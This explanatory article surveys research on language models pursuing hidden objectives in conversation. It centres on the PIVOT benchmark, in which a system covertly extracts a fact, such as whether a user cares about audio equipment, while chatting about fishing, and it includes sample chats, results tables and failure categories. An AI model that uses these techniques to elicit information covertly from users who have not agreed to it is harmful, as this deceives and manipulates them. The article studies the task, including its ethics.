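# Why language models struggle to pursue a goal across a conversation on the user's topic

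## What does it mean for a chat to serve a goal the user has not been told?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to hold conversations. People mostly use them to get something, such as an answer or a draft, so the user usually sets the goal of the conversation.

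Whoever runs a chatbot can give it a purpose. A hospital might use one to find out whether an elderly patient is eating properly, and a shop might use one to get a good price for a used television. The purpose is a hidden objective if the system has it before the chat starts and nobody has told the user about it. To pursue a hidden objective, the system has to carry on a conversation about whatever the user cares about and, within a limited number of messages, get something from it that the user had no reason to bring up.

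### How a chat model produces a reply

The operator of a chat model writes instructions, called the system prompt, which the user normally does not see. Each time the user sends a message, software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one text, and the model continues that text with its next reply. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, the interface keeps no memory by default, so the developer's program sends the full conversation again with every request.

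In the simplest set-up, a hidden objective is a line or two at the top of a growing transcript. The objective's wording stays the same throughout the chat, and there is no separate record of progress unless a developer builds one. At every message, the model has to work out again whether the user has already given the answer it is seeking and whether this is a good moment to pursue it. Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out private reasoning before they reply (it is on by default in Claude Opus 5.5), and this at least gives them a place to work these things out.

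Training is much of the reason a model follows the user's latest message over the system prompt, even though both are in the text. After learning to predict text, a chat model usually goes through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its replies become a score and the model learns to write replies that score well. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this score, which rates a single reply given the conversation so far, from the value of a whole conversation given a person's goal. Standard training raises the first, but a person with a goal cares about the second, and replies that each score well may not add up to a conversation that serves the goal. For example, when someone writing an article reaches the ending, a finished conclusion looks more helpful than a question about whether to keep the lively tone of the introduction,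 but the question may lead to a better article.

In that example, the goal at least belongs to the user. A hidden objective is further from what the user wants, because a question about earphones doesn't help someone who has just written about fishing.

In *What's Missing From LLM Chatbots* (The Gradient, 2024), Kenneth Li similarly argued that the original form of this training treats each reply as a one-step problem, so the model never has to plan across turns (a turn is one message by one party). *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that work on instruction training relied mainly on question-and-answer data with no earlier conversation, and that many open models learned to handle longer conversations only as a by-product. Both accounts describe the models of 2023 and 2024, but Deng's *Towards Human-centered Proactive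 Conversational AI* (2026) still described the typical system as one that follows while the user leads.

*Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) provides newer and more direct evidence. In the study, eleven downloadable models answered a question and then wrote the user's next message. If a model has absorbed how people react to its answers, that message should respond to the answer. It seldom did. The largest model in the Qwen3.5 family solved 96.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, yet five of the family's eight models never produced a real reaction on those problems when they wrote their most likely continuation. A common failure was repeating the original question word for word. When the models could sample less likely wordings, one mid-sized Qwen model's rate of real reactions rose from 0% to 22%, so it has some of the ability but doesn't show it by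 default. This is still indirect evidence about steering a chat. A model that writes a poor user message might still foresee the user's reaction while writing its own message, and a solved arithmetic problem gives a user little to react to.

### Taking the initiative

Researchers use the term "proactive dialogue" for conversation in which the system takes the initiative towards an aim instead of only answering the user. *A Survey on Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2023), the first survey of the field, borrows the idea from research on behaviour in organisations. The survey's definition also requires the system to anticipate how its moves will affect itself and the user.

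People use the word "proactive" more loosely than that. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) criticizes applying the label even to systems that send reminders or recommend content. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. It excludes a timer that the user set yesterday, because the timer initiates the interaction but makes no choice. It also excludes a system that only picks the wording for something the user has already requested. Finally, it requires the system's objective to include some benefit that the user would endorse or that both sides share, which would rule out a chatbot that haggles purely for its owner. Most dialogue research counts such a chatbot as proactive, as does the definition above.

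*Prompting and Evaluating Large Language Models for Proactive Dialogues* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compares three standard types of the task.

In the first, the system asks for clarification. One test item is a short text about Santa Claus, who gives his reindeer candy to keep up their energy and a good meal so that he won't have to share his cookies. A user asks why Santa makes sure they are well fed. The question has two possible answers, and a good reply asks which one the user means. ChatGPT, with ordinary instructions, guessed and answered that the reindeer need energy for the journey. A system that asks takes the initiative, but it does so to serve the user's own goal, so no goal is hidden.

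The second family is target-guided dialogue, in which the system steers the conversation from any starting topic to a target topic the user has not been told. *Target-Guided Open-Domain Conversation* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the task with a chat that starts from someone being tired and has to arrive at e-books. Each message must follow naturally from the conversation, and the conversation must reach the target. These requirements compete. If the target is "cat" and the user has just mentioned going to a movie, asking whether the user likes cats reaches the target immediately but doesn't follow naturally, while a system that makes only smooth replies may never reach it. The usual solution is a chain of short steps, as in the survey's example of moving from music to K-pop to the K-pop group Blackpink.

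In non-collaborative dialogue, the two parties' aims conflict. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a collection of 6,682 conversations in which people bargained over goods from real online advertisements. In one, a seller lists a ten-year-old television at $275, and the buyer has a private target of $192. The buyer opens at $150, the seller counters with $245 and free delivery, and they settle on $225, delivered. Persuasion is also non-collaborative, as when a system tries to get the user to donate to charity. In both cases, the system can only do better by moving the other party away from the outcome that party would otherwise have reached.

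### Learning about earphones while talking about fishing

None of these families quite covers the hospital's problem. The patient wants to talk about gardening, and the system must find out about the patient's appetite while keeping the chat on that topic. *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics* (Sato, Baba and colleagues, 2025) turns this problem into a test called PIVOT. The system must learn the user's answer to a preset question while chatting on a topic that may be unrelated to it. Raters must not find any message abrupt, meaning out of place given the topic and the chat so far.

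A person playing the user receives a topic and a few invented facts to act out, half of them stated in the negative. The system receives the same topic and a yes-or-no question, made from one of those facts, that only the system sees. The topic and question are paired at random, so they may have no obvious link. The system opens by proposing the topic and then has eight more messages of at most 30 words each. It is instructed to keep trying until the answer is clear, but also to avoid anything the user might find abrupt.

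In the paper's example chat, the topic is fishing and the hidden question is whether the user is particular about audio equipment. The invented facts about the user are that they like staring up at the sky, dislike cold drinks and are particular about audio equipment.

The system proposes fishing, and the user says they went last weekend but didn't catch much. The system expresses sympathy and asks what the user does while waiting. The user replies that they don't do much and that it can get boring. The system mentions that some people listen to music while they wait and asks whether the user ever does. The user hasn't tried it but might. The system then pursues its undisclosed goal by asking, "Do you use high-end earphones?" It suggests that it might be better to leave them at home, because they could fall in the ocean. The user agrees, points out that salty air could also damage them, decides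 not to take "my pricey stuff" and asks what music would go well with fishing.

That reply contains the answer. The user never claims to be particular about audio equipment, but someone who owns expensive earphones and worries about salt in the air probably is, and an outsider reading the chat could infer this. If the user had replied that they only buy cheap earphones, that would have served the goal equally well, because the system only needs to learn whether the user is particular or not.

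The question about earphones sounds natural partly because the conversation had moved from waiting to boredom to music, and at each step the system picked up something the user had just written. The remark about the ocean also helps. Earphones have no obvious connection with fishing, and the remark supplies one by turning a question about the user's possessions into advice about a fishing trip. Sato and colleagues single out that sentence as the one that explains how the question relates to the topic. If the system had asked the question without it, right after hearing about the poor catch, it would probably have got the same answer, but the user would have wondered where the question came from.

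Like PIVOT, target-guided dialogue involves a hidden aim and a demand for smoothness, but a target-guided system has to leave the starting topic. It can also reach its target without the user's help, since Tang and colleagues count the target as reached when either party mentions it or a similar word. In PIVOT, the system has to get an answer that only the user can supply, and keep the conversation about fishing before, during and after the question. GPT-4o and two other leading models of 2024 met both demands in at most 12% of their chats.

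### Who would want such a system

Sato and colleagues mainly have care for older people in mind. Researchers had already proposed systems that ask older users carefully prepared questions during casual chat, such as what season it is or how their appetite has been, and pass the answers to doctors who diagnose dementia. Their second example is a news system that quickly learns a few facts about someone so it can choose which stories to bring up. Companies could also use such chats for customer research, to learn what their customers own or prefer without sending them a survey.

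A questionnaire would collect the same facts faster and with less risk of misreading. The argument for a chat is that people will put up with it for longer, which could matter more than speed for daily check-ups but matters less where one answer is enough. It also matters what the user already knows. A patient who has signed up for check-ups by chat knows that questions will come, though not when. A shopper who thinks the conversation is only about fishing has not agreed to such questions, which is an ethical problem as well as a practical one. Even a system with good aims can put people off. *Towards Human-centered Proactive Conversational Agents* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2024) argues that users find initiative without restraint intrusive.

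### Aim, move and wording

A system that takes the initiative needs a goal, a next move, and a way to phrase that move. The bargaining system that He and colleagues built handles these separately. One component reduces each incoming message to a bare move, such as proposing a price of 150. A second, the dialogue policy, uses the sequence of moves so far to pick the next one from fewer than ten types. A third finds a sentence to express it, so "propose 50 dollars" can become a boast about a brand-new bike or a plain offer. The researchers could train the policy to get the best price for itself, reach an even deal, or keep the conversation going as long as possible, without changing the component that writes the sentences. They separated the two because when earlier researchers had trained a single network to pursue a goal directly in words, its sentences often became ungrammatical or repetitive.

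A language model given only a system prompt does all of this in one step. Deng and colleagues write ordinary prompting as p(r | D, C), the probability of a reply r given the background D and the conversation C. In their proactive version, p(a, r | D, C, A), the model first chooses an act a, such as asking a clarifying question or answering directly, from a list A, and then writes the reply.

In the fishing chat, the system's aim is to learn about audio equipment. Once the user has mentioned the expensive equipment, that aim ends and the system should just talk about fishing. Its moves are to raise music when the user admits to boredom and to ask about earphones one exchange later. The remark about the ocean is mostly wording, though giving a reason is arguably a move in itself, so the boundary between moves and wording is not sharp. Tang and colleagues treat whether to act, what to do and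 how to deliver it as parts of a single decision, because what a system is about to do affects whether this is a good time to do it. For example, the earphones question fits after the talk of music but would have been odd two messages earlier.

PIVOT tests only part of this. The researchers supply the aim, so the system never has to choose which of twenty check-up questions is worth asking today. It still has to find the right moment to ask, word the question well, and detect when the user has answered it. Raters give the same low score, "abrupt", whether a question comes at a bad moment or is clumsily worded.

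## How often do models get the answer without leaving the user's topic?

In April 2025, Sato and colleagues reported the first PIVOT experiment, which tested three leading models of 2024. The best of them, GPT-4o, got the answer without an abrupt message in 6 of its 50 chats. People had the same result when the researchers put them in the model's place. The November version of the paper renames the task Proactive Information Acquisition (PIA) but reports the same results.

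### Who knew what

The three models were OpenAI's GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each held 50 chats, and human speakers took the system's role in another 50. The researchers recruited 200 people as conversation partners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

The topics were 50 noun phrases, such as "motorcycle", from an existing collection of conversations. The users' invented facts came from another collection, which describes each character in three to five sentences. Invented facts protect the users' privacy and let other researchers rerun the same test, but they probably also made the users easier to question. The users had to chat about the topic without contradicting the facts. Because they had nothing personal to hide, they would normally have answered a direct question truthfully.

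The models received instructions but no example chats. They had to ask "naturally and subtly", but could rephrase the question or split it over several messages. If the conversation strayed, they had to bring it back to the topic. The models sent abrupt messages even though the instructions explained what would make a message abrupt, such as content with no apparent link to the topic or a forced association.

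PIVOT's design allows several hidden questions per chat. Sato and colleagues used only one, which is the simplest version of the task.

### How the raters scored a chat

Three raters who took no part in the chats judged abruptness. Three others judged whether the user's answer had come out.

The first group scored each of the system's eight messages from 1 to 3. A 3 meant most people would not find the message abrupt, a 2 meant some might, and a 1 meant many would. A message passed if at least two raters gave it a 3, and the chat passed only if all eight messages did. The raters were given a few guidelines, because raters in a preliminary survey had agreed more when they had some. In a chat about basketball, for example, a message about the Lakers is fine, and so is a new subtopic if the message stays mainly on the original topic. An odd combination, such as asking whether someone enjoys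 online shopping while painting, should get a lower score.

The second group of raters read the whole chat and decided whether it allowed a clear inference about the user's answer, a tentative guess or no guess. Raters who made an inference or a guess also recorded whether they thought the answer was yes or no. The system counted as having acquired the answer if at least two raters recorded the same one.

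These criteria are strict about abruptness and lenient about the answer. A chat fails if even one message might seem abrupt to some people, but it counts as getting the answer if two raters make the same tentative guess. Nobody checks that guess against the facts the user received, so if both raters misread an ambiguous reply in the same way, a wrong answer counts as a success. This was probably rare, since users couldn't contradict their facts, but a doctor relying on the answers would want to know how often it happened.

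The raters agreed well. Fleiss' kappa, the usual measure of agreement among three or more raters, is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.743 for whether a message was abrupt and 0.764 for whether the answer was yes, no or impossible to predict. If raters called a fifth of all messages abrupt, two raters labeling at random at that rate would agree on 68% of messages, and a kappa of 0.743 would mean that the real raters agreed on about 92%. Even if every disagreement were a random slip, an acceptable message would fail only if two raters made the same slip on it. This would cause only about one flawless chat in 25 to fail, far too few to explain the results below.

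Agreement between outside raters doesn't show that the users felt the same way, because the scores don't include the users' own impressions. Someone in a friendly chat may forgive a change of direction that looks strange to a person rating the transcript.

### The results

| Who played the system | Answer acquired | No abrupt message | Both (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41 of 50 (82%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |
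| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46 of 50 (92%) | 3 of 50 (6%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 of 50 (84%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Humans | 44 of 50 (88%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 6 of 50 (12%) |

Together, the models got the answer to their hidden question in 129 of 150 chats and wrote at least one abrupt message in 132. Some of the abrupt messages raised the question without any lead-in, and others kept pursuing it after the user had already answered.

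The high acquisition rates are not very impressive by themselves, because a system that ignored the topic and asked its question in the first message would probably get the answer almost every time. Similarly, a system that never asked would rarely sound abrupt. The difficulty is getting the answer without sounding abrupt in the same chat, and the two goals seem to conflict. GPT-4o got the answer in 35 of the 39 chats in which it wrote an abrupt message, but in only 6 of the 11 chats without one. Across all three models, the figures are 122 of 132 and 7 of 18. Many chats probably had no abrupt message because the model never pressed for the answer. The people who played the system show the same pattern, getting the answer in 38 of 40 chats with an abrupt message and 6 of 10 without one.

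The instructions may have influenced this balance. Sato and colleagues told the models to avoid abruptness and to keep asking until the answer was clear, and a model can follow the second instruction simply by asking again. With more emphasis on smoothness, the models might have had more clean chats but fewer answers, and so not necessarily more successes. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on their prompts, although they wrote the prompts after much trial and error.

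### People did no better

The people in the experiment had as many successes as GPT-4o, with slightly more answers and one fewer clean chat. The April version of the paper concludes from the 12% that recent models "cannot solve this task", and the same conclusion would apply to the people.

People failed about as often as GPT-4o did, mostly by getting the answer but sounding abrupt. They haven't had training that rewards each reply separately, so the model's low score may not be due to such training or to anything else peculiar to language models. People and models may have failed for different reasons and got similar scores by chance, but a simpler explanation is that the task is hard for anyone who hasn't prepared for it.

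PIVOT pairs topics and questions at random, so some pairs may have no link that anyone could make sound natural in eight short messages. Its rules also seem to exclude the way people usually deal with this problem. Someone at dinner who wants to know something unrelated to the conversation says "by the way", asks, and then returns to the subject, and friends rarely mind. PIVOT's raters would probably mark that message as abrupt, because its content has nothing to do with the topic.

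These people may be a weak standard. Sato and colleagues describe them only as human speakers and do not report how they recruited them, or whether the speakers practised or had any reason to try hard. They were probably crowdworkers, like the users. A nurse who takes medical histories all day might do much better. A later system that the same researchers built around GPT-4o succeeded in 40% of its chats, which is direct evidence that a higher score is possible.

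The reply is right that 12% is not the best anyone can do, but that doesn't show that models have a special weakness. Showing that would require people who do clearly better than the models under the same rules, and the experiment includes no such people. Testing practised interviewers would be inexpensive, and we would learn more about the cause of the low scores than by testing another 2024 model.

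The comparison with people matters less to a hospital deciding whether to use a chatbot. If patients find the chatbot's questions jarring, that is a problem for the hospital even if an untrained volunteer's questions would also have jarred them.

### From clean chats to clean messages

Because a single abrupt message fails a chat, a model can write mostly acceptable messages and still have very few clean chats. A rough calculation shows how large this effect is. Suppose that every message has the same probability q of passing, and that whether one message passes has no effect on the others. The probability that all eight pass is then q⁸. GPT-4o had 22% clean chats, so

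q⁸ = 0.22, which gives q = 0.22^(1/8) ≈ 0.83.

On these assumptions, about 83% of GPT-4o's messages were fine, compared with about 82% of people's, 73% of Gemini's and 70% of Claude's.

GPT-4o acquired the answer in 82% of its chats. By the same formula, to keep 82% of its chats clean as well, it would need q = 0.82^(1/8), or about 97.5%. The share of abrupt messages would have to fall about sevenfold, from about 17% to 2.5%. A modest improvement in each message could therefore raise the share of clean chats a lot, but a high share is hard to reach.

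The assumption that messages are independent is surely wrong. The true share of good messages is lower than 83% if abrupt messages cluster in a few difficult chats, and about 90% if each failed chat contains exactly one abrupt message.

It may be more realistic to assume that most messages are ordinary small talk and that the risk lies mainly in the probe, the question the system uses to try to get the information. Suppose a chat has seven messages of small talk, each of which passes 99% of the time, and one probe. For 22% of chats to be clean, the probe would have to pass only about 24% of the time. The same result could therefore come from a model that is a little clumsy throughout or from one that makes small talk well but fails the probe about three times out of four. The share of clean chats can't distinguish between these models, even though the first would need better conversation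 in general and the second would need help with a single decision.

### How much can 50 chats show?

These success rates are imprecise because each system had only fifty chats. GPT-4o succeeded in six (12%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 24%. This interval is the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. Claude succeeded once, and its interval runs from just above 0% to about 11%. Gemini never succeeded, and its interval extends up to 7%.

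GPT-4o and people each succeeded in six of 50 chats, but samples this small could produce that tie even if people were about 13 percentage points better or worse than GPT-4o. The ranking of the models is also uncertain. If Claude and the human speakers were equally good, a gap as large as six successes to one would still appear about 11% of the time. For Gemini's gap of six to zero, the figure is just under 3%, so there is reasonable evidence that Gemini did worse than people. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the models were not good at the task, because the top of GPT-4o's range of plausible success rates is below one chat in four.

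Sato and colleagues partly repeated this test once, when they evaluated their later system. They ran GPT-4o again with only the basic instructions, on 50 new combinations of topics and facts. It got the answer in 74% of chats, had no abrupt message in 38%, and did both in 16%. The share of chats with no abrupt message rose from 22% to 38%, although the approach was essentially the same. The new topics may have been easier, but chance could also produce a difference of that size. The two runs together give 14 successes in 100 chats, with an interval of about 9% to 22%, which is a better estimate for GPT-4o than the 12% from the first run alone.

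### What about newer models?

All of these results come from 2024 models, and the tested version of GPT-4o was more than two and a half years old by December 2026. No published study appears to have repeated PIVOT on any model released in 2025 or 2026. Nobody knows how today's leading models would score, and the 12% should not be used as an estimate.

Models that reason before replying might well do better than the 2024 models in the experiment, which wrote their messages without a separate stage of private reasoning. A model in thinking mode can consider several ways to raise the question and reject the strange ones before the user sees anything. Sato and colleagues suggested trying step-by-step reasoning next, but whether it would help in PIVOT is still an open question.

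In the closest later test, *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied customer service chatbots that had to answer a customer's question while also getting a preset piece of information from the customer. They built each case from two questions in the same collection, giving one to the customer to ask and the other to the chatbot as its hidden aim. In one collection, for example, both questions concern finance, so the gap between them is usually smaller than the gap between fishing and earphones. Most of the customers were simulated by language models, which were instructed to refuse in certain situations, such as when the chatbot interrupted a complaint. Each chat ended as soon as the chatbot got the information, or after eight turns.

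The study mainly tested a trained module that decides when to ask, but the researchers also tried prompting alone. With the better of two prompting methods, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, got the information in 86% of chats. Qwen3 8B, a small open model from 2025, got it in 61%. The simulated customers rejected or ignored 50% of GPT-4o mini's probes and 60% of Qwen's. Without any instruction to seek the information, neither model ever got it.

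As in PIVOT, models often got the answer and often met resistance on the way. But a rejected probe wasn't necessarily abrupt, since a customer may decline even a smooth question, and these customers had scripts that told them when to decline. Human raters and an LLM judge (a language model that scores conversations) both gave GPT-4o mini about 4 out of 5 for how logically its probes fitted the conversation. These averages can't be converted into PIVOT's measure, which is whether every message in a chat was acceptable.

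The study does give some support to the idea that PIVOT is hard because its topics and questions are unrelated. Huang and colleagues had two people select 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones, mainly by how close the customer's question was to the information the chatbot wanted. On the finance questions, the same prompting method succeeded in 93% of the easy cases and 85% of the hard ones, while the share of probes that customers rejected or ignored rose from 33% to 50%. Distance therefore seems to reduce customers' willingness to engage more than it reduces the chatbot's chance of getting the answer. PIVOT pairs topics and questions at random, so they are probably even less related than in these hard cases.

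Some newer work is less similar to PIVOT than it sounds. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports an "information acquisition rate", which is the number of missing details about the user's own vague request that the model recovers per turn spent asking. Such questions wouldn't seem out of place to a user who wants help, and the user has good reason to answer them.

The only evidence on much newer models comes from other kinds of goal. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, tested Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash on tasks that included bargaining with a simulated seller. In thinking mode, Qwen bought at or below its target price in 13% of chats and DeepSeek in 7%. When the same models sent each message in the format they normally use to operate outside software, which also preserved their private reasoning from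 earlier turns, the rates rose to 29% and 16%. These percentages can't be compared with PIVOT's, because bargaining is a different task from asking about earphones during a chat about fishing. But if changing how the conversation reaches the model can double its success rate, the 2024 result may depend a good deal on the plain set-up that Sato and colleagues used.

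## What do the failed conversations look like?

To see what went wrong in the failed chats, Sato and colleagues took 20 chats with an abrupt message from each of the three models for the April 2025 version of their paper, and sorted the first abrupt message in each chat into one of four kinds. For the November version, they sorted all 132 of the models' chats that contained an abrupt message.

| What the first abrupt message did | 60 sampled chats | All 132 chats |
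|---|---|---|
| Raised the hidden question from nowhere | 10 (17%) | 30 (23%) |
| Linked it to the topic by a strained connection | 20 (33%) | 38 (29%) |
| Dwelt on it after a natural link | 21 (35%) | 50 (38%) |
| Pressed on after the user had given the answer | 9 (15%) | 14 (11%) |

In about nine chats out of ten, the first abrupt message came while the model was still trying to get the answer.

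Pressing on was probably more common than it looks, because the counts include only the first abrupt message in each chat. A model can press on only once it has the answer, and by then many chats already contained another kind of abrupt message. The published counts don't show which model made which error. They also leave out the 40 chats in which a person played the system and sounded abrupt. People succeeded no more often than GPT-4o, so it would help to know whether they failed in the same ways.

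### The four errors

In a chat about fairy tales, the model had to find out whether the user liked to exercise. The user answered the opening message by saying that they enjoy clothes with logos, presumably one of their invented facts. The model remarked that fairy tales don't usually feature logos, and the user disagreed. The model replied that it had never noticed any and asked, "Are you physically active?"

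Here the model lacked the ability to link the question to the topic. It could have asked, for example, whether the user would be fit enough to climb Rapunzel's tower. The user's remark about logos gave it little to work with, but the model didn't attempt a connection.

In a chat about tattoos, the hidden question was whether the user was addicted to caffeine. The model asked whether the user had any tattoos and how they cared for them each day. The user said they just kept them moisturized. The model asked which lotion they preferred, added that some people find tattoo care as essential as their morning coffee, and asked whether the user drank coffee.

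This model did look for a link, and its question about a daily routine may have been an attempt to prepare one. But the user replied about moisturizer, without mentioning mornings or drinks, and the model brought up coffee anyway. It lacked the ability to prepare the link over several turns. It could have asked how the user gets through a long session in the tattooist's chair, and brought up coffee after the user replied.

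Preparation isn't always necessary, though. In 24 of the 35 successful chats that Sato and colleagues examined, the system asked its decisive question without leading up to it. The kind of link between the topic and the question seems to matter more. The researchers compared 103 successful chats from their full collection of 650 with 70 in which the system got the answer but sounded abrupt. In 44% of the failed chats, compared with 14% of the successful ones, the system either used no link or relied on something that the topic and the question merely had in common, as in the comparison between tattoo care and coffee. Still, more than half of the failed chats used a stronger kind of link, such as an activity that takes place at the same time as the topic, so a good kind of link doesn't guarantee a smooth message.

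The motorcycle chat shows the most common error. The model had to learn whether the user liked spending time in the kitchen. It asked whether the user rode, mentioned the scenery, and said riding must be a great way to clear your head after a long day. The user agreed that it helped them cool off. The model then asked what they did to unwind after a long day.

The conversation moves naturally from riding to relaxing, and cooking is a plausible next step. But the last message has nothing to do with motorcycles, so the model lacks the ability to return to the topic. Asking whether the user cooks after a long ride or stops at a diner on the way home would have kept the conversation on motorcycles while moving it closer to the kitchen.

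This is also the mildest of the four examples. A user might find the question about unwinding odd only because they had more or less just answered it. The raters' guidelines called for a lower score when a message focused on a side subject, as the motorcycle message does. The largest group of errors may therefore depend more on PIVOT's strict rule about staying on topic than the other groups do. Someone who asks about fairy tales and gets a question about their fitness would probably notice the change of subject even without a guideline.

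In the last example, the topic was gossip and the model's goal was to find out whether the user enjoyed swimming. The user said they had recently travelled somewhere new and had many adventures there, such as swimming and camping. The model replied that this sounded amazing and asked whether the user had enjoyed the swimming.

Sato and colleagues treat the answer as already known at that point, so they think the model should have noticed it had met its aim and gone back to gossip. But the user had only said that they went swimming, which people sometimes do without enjoying it. The model was instructed to keep trying until it got "clear answers", whereas PIVOT counts an answer as acquired if two raters make the same tentative guess. A model that follows its instructions closely will therefore sometimes ask one more question than the raters think necessary. This difference in standards may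 explain some of the extra questions, and clearer instructions might prevent them.

### Recognizing an abrupt message

A model might send an abrupt message because it can't recognize abruptness, or because it can but never checks. To find out which, Sato and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the system's messages on the human raters' scale of 1 to 3, and again counted anything below a 3 as abrupt. They gave GPT-4o the topic and the chat so far, but not the hidden question.

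Three measures describe how well its ratings matched the raters'. Recall is the share of the truly abrupt messages (those the raters called abrupt) that the model flagged. Precision is the share of the flagged messages that were truly abrupt. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. A model that flags every message has perfect recall but poor precision, and one that flags only the most glaring case has high precision but poor recall.

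Without training for the task, GPT-4o had a recall of 26.5%, a precision of 82.6% and an F1 of 40.1 out of 100. At those rates, it would catch 53 of 200 abrupt messages and wrongly flag about 11 acceptable ones. This F1 is poor, because flagging every message would score 33 if a fifth of them were abrupt.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o further, or fine-tuned it, on 109 of the 200 chats from the first experiment, which contained 872 rated messages. They tested it on the other 91, which had different topics and questions. Recall rose to 87.4%, precision to 89.5% and F1 to 88.5. For every 200 abrupt messages, the detector would catch about 175 and wrongly flag about 20 acceptable ones. Adding 450 more chats to the training set raised F1 only to 89.8.

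The detector probably came close to the limit set by the human raters' own disagreements. If a fifth of messages are abrupt, the agreement among the raters implies that one rater's labels would get an F1 of about 80 when scored against another's. The detector's task was somewhat easier, because it had to match the majority of three raters, which is less erratic than one person.

Sato and colleagues conclude that the models could recognize the abruptness of their own messages if they were trained on human ratings and then explicitly reconsidered what they had written. The models that held the chats had no such training, and an untrained GPT-4o that checked its own drafts would presumably miss about three-quarters of the abrupt ones. Asking a model to check each message before sending it is therefore not enough unless the model has also learned what these raters find abrupt.

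It is less clear what the training taught the model. Fewer than 900 rated messages seem too few to teach conversational manners from scratch, and the untrained model was usually right when it flagged something, so its standard may just have been too lenient. Another test in the paper gives this idea some support. Sato and colleagues put three rated examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, and tested GPT-4o on all 200 chats. Recall rose from 35.7% to 67.0%, but precision fell from 81.2% to 67.0%, so the examples made the model stricter but its flags less accurate. Fifteen examples worked no better than three. Fine-tuning on other models' chats gave an F1 of 87.8, so the detector did not need to have seen the style of the models it was judging.

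Unequal instructions may also explain part of the gap. The human raters had the guideline about messages that concentrate on a side subject, which GPT-4o's instructions left out. Those instructions did warn about unnatural associations, which covers the coffee question, but a model following them could reasonably have accepted the question about unwinding. Nobody has reported how well an untrained model does with the full guidelines.

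Newer models may need less teaching. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models, none specially trained for the task, to say at each user message whether the user had changed the subject. On question-and-answer conversations, GPT-4o had an F1 of 70, while two reasoning models from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, had 94 and 97. The differences were smaller on casual chats, which are more like PIVOT's, with GPT-4o at 62, Claude at 70 and o3 at 76. Reasoning didn't always help, as a smaller reasoning model from DeepSeek did worse than GPT-4o on both kinds of conversation. Noticing where two conversations were joined is also easier than deciding whether coffee belongs in a chat about tattoos. These results make it likely that some later models would beat GPT-4o's untrained score of 40.1, but we can't tell by how much.

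### Recognizing that the user has answered

In the other test, which concerned persistence, GPT-4o classified the user's answer in each of the 200 finished chats as yes, no or impossible to guess. It had the same instructions as the human raters and no examples or training. Its labels matched theirs in 88% of the chats.

Sato and colleagues infer that the models can recognize when they have enough information but sometimes keep asking anyway. This is plausible, but the 88% is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The raters found an answer in 173 of the 200 chats, so a model that always assumed there was an answer, and always read it correctly, would have matched them in 86.5% of chats even if it couldn't tell which chats contained one. The result shows that GPT-4o is good at working out what the user's answer was, but not how often it would think it had an answer when it had none, or miss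 one that was there.

To avoid pressing on, a model also has to notice the answer as soon as the user gives it, but in this test GPT-4o saw the whole chat. By the end, the user may have repeated the answer or made it clearer, perhaps because the model kept pressing. If the traveller in the gossip chat had gone on to say that the swimming was wonderful, the finished chat would have been much easier to judge than the chat was when the model made its mistake. A better test would stop each chat just before the answer and again just after it, and ask the model both times whether it knew the answer. The raters marked the messages that contained the answer, so this wouldn't require new conversations.

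Even with these reservations, it would be surprising if GPT-4o could find the answer in a finished chat but regularly missed it one message after the user gave it. More likely, it doesn't check whether the user has answered when it writes its reply. The test only required it to say whether the answer was there. During the chat, it had to write a friendly message of at most 30 words about gossip and was instructed to keep asking, and nothing required it to decide first whether it still had anything to ask.

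Sinha and colleagues observed a similar gap within a single reply. Each model had to say whether the user had changed the subject and list the earlier messages that were still relevant. After a change of subject, that list should be empty. On the casual chats, GPT-4o mini was the best of the ten models at spotting changes, with an F1 of 81, yet it listed old messages as relevant at every change. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies a comparable gap in moral choices, where a model judges an action wrong as an observer and then takes it as the agent.

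Making the model state its judgement before it replies doesn't always work, since the judgement has to be right and the model has to act on it. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) gave small open models a problem in pieces, one per message, so that a good model would wait for the last piece before answering. They tried having the model declare whether it had enough information yet, and having a separate judge decide when it could answer. Neither made much difference, and some of these measures made the results worse. Training the models to wait, and then to answer as they would if they had received the whole problem at once, recovered at least three-quarters of the lost performance on mathematics problems. However, those models are much less capable than today's leading ones, and waiting for information is different from realizing that you already have it.

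More recent models can also misjudge this in the other direction. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash needed to ask for missing facts one at a time until only one answer remained possible. Someone who knows only that an animal can swim, for example, can't tell whether it is a penguin or a dolphin. The models often stopped asking too early. On logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. These puzzles don't require tact, and the models weren't told to keep asking until the answer was clear, so a model that stops too soon here might still keep going in PIVOT. But the results suggest that models in 2026 still had trouble judging when they knew enough.

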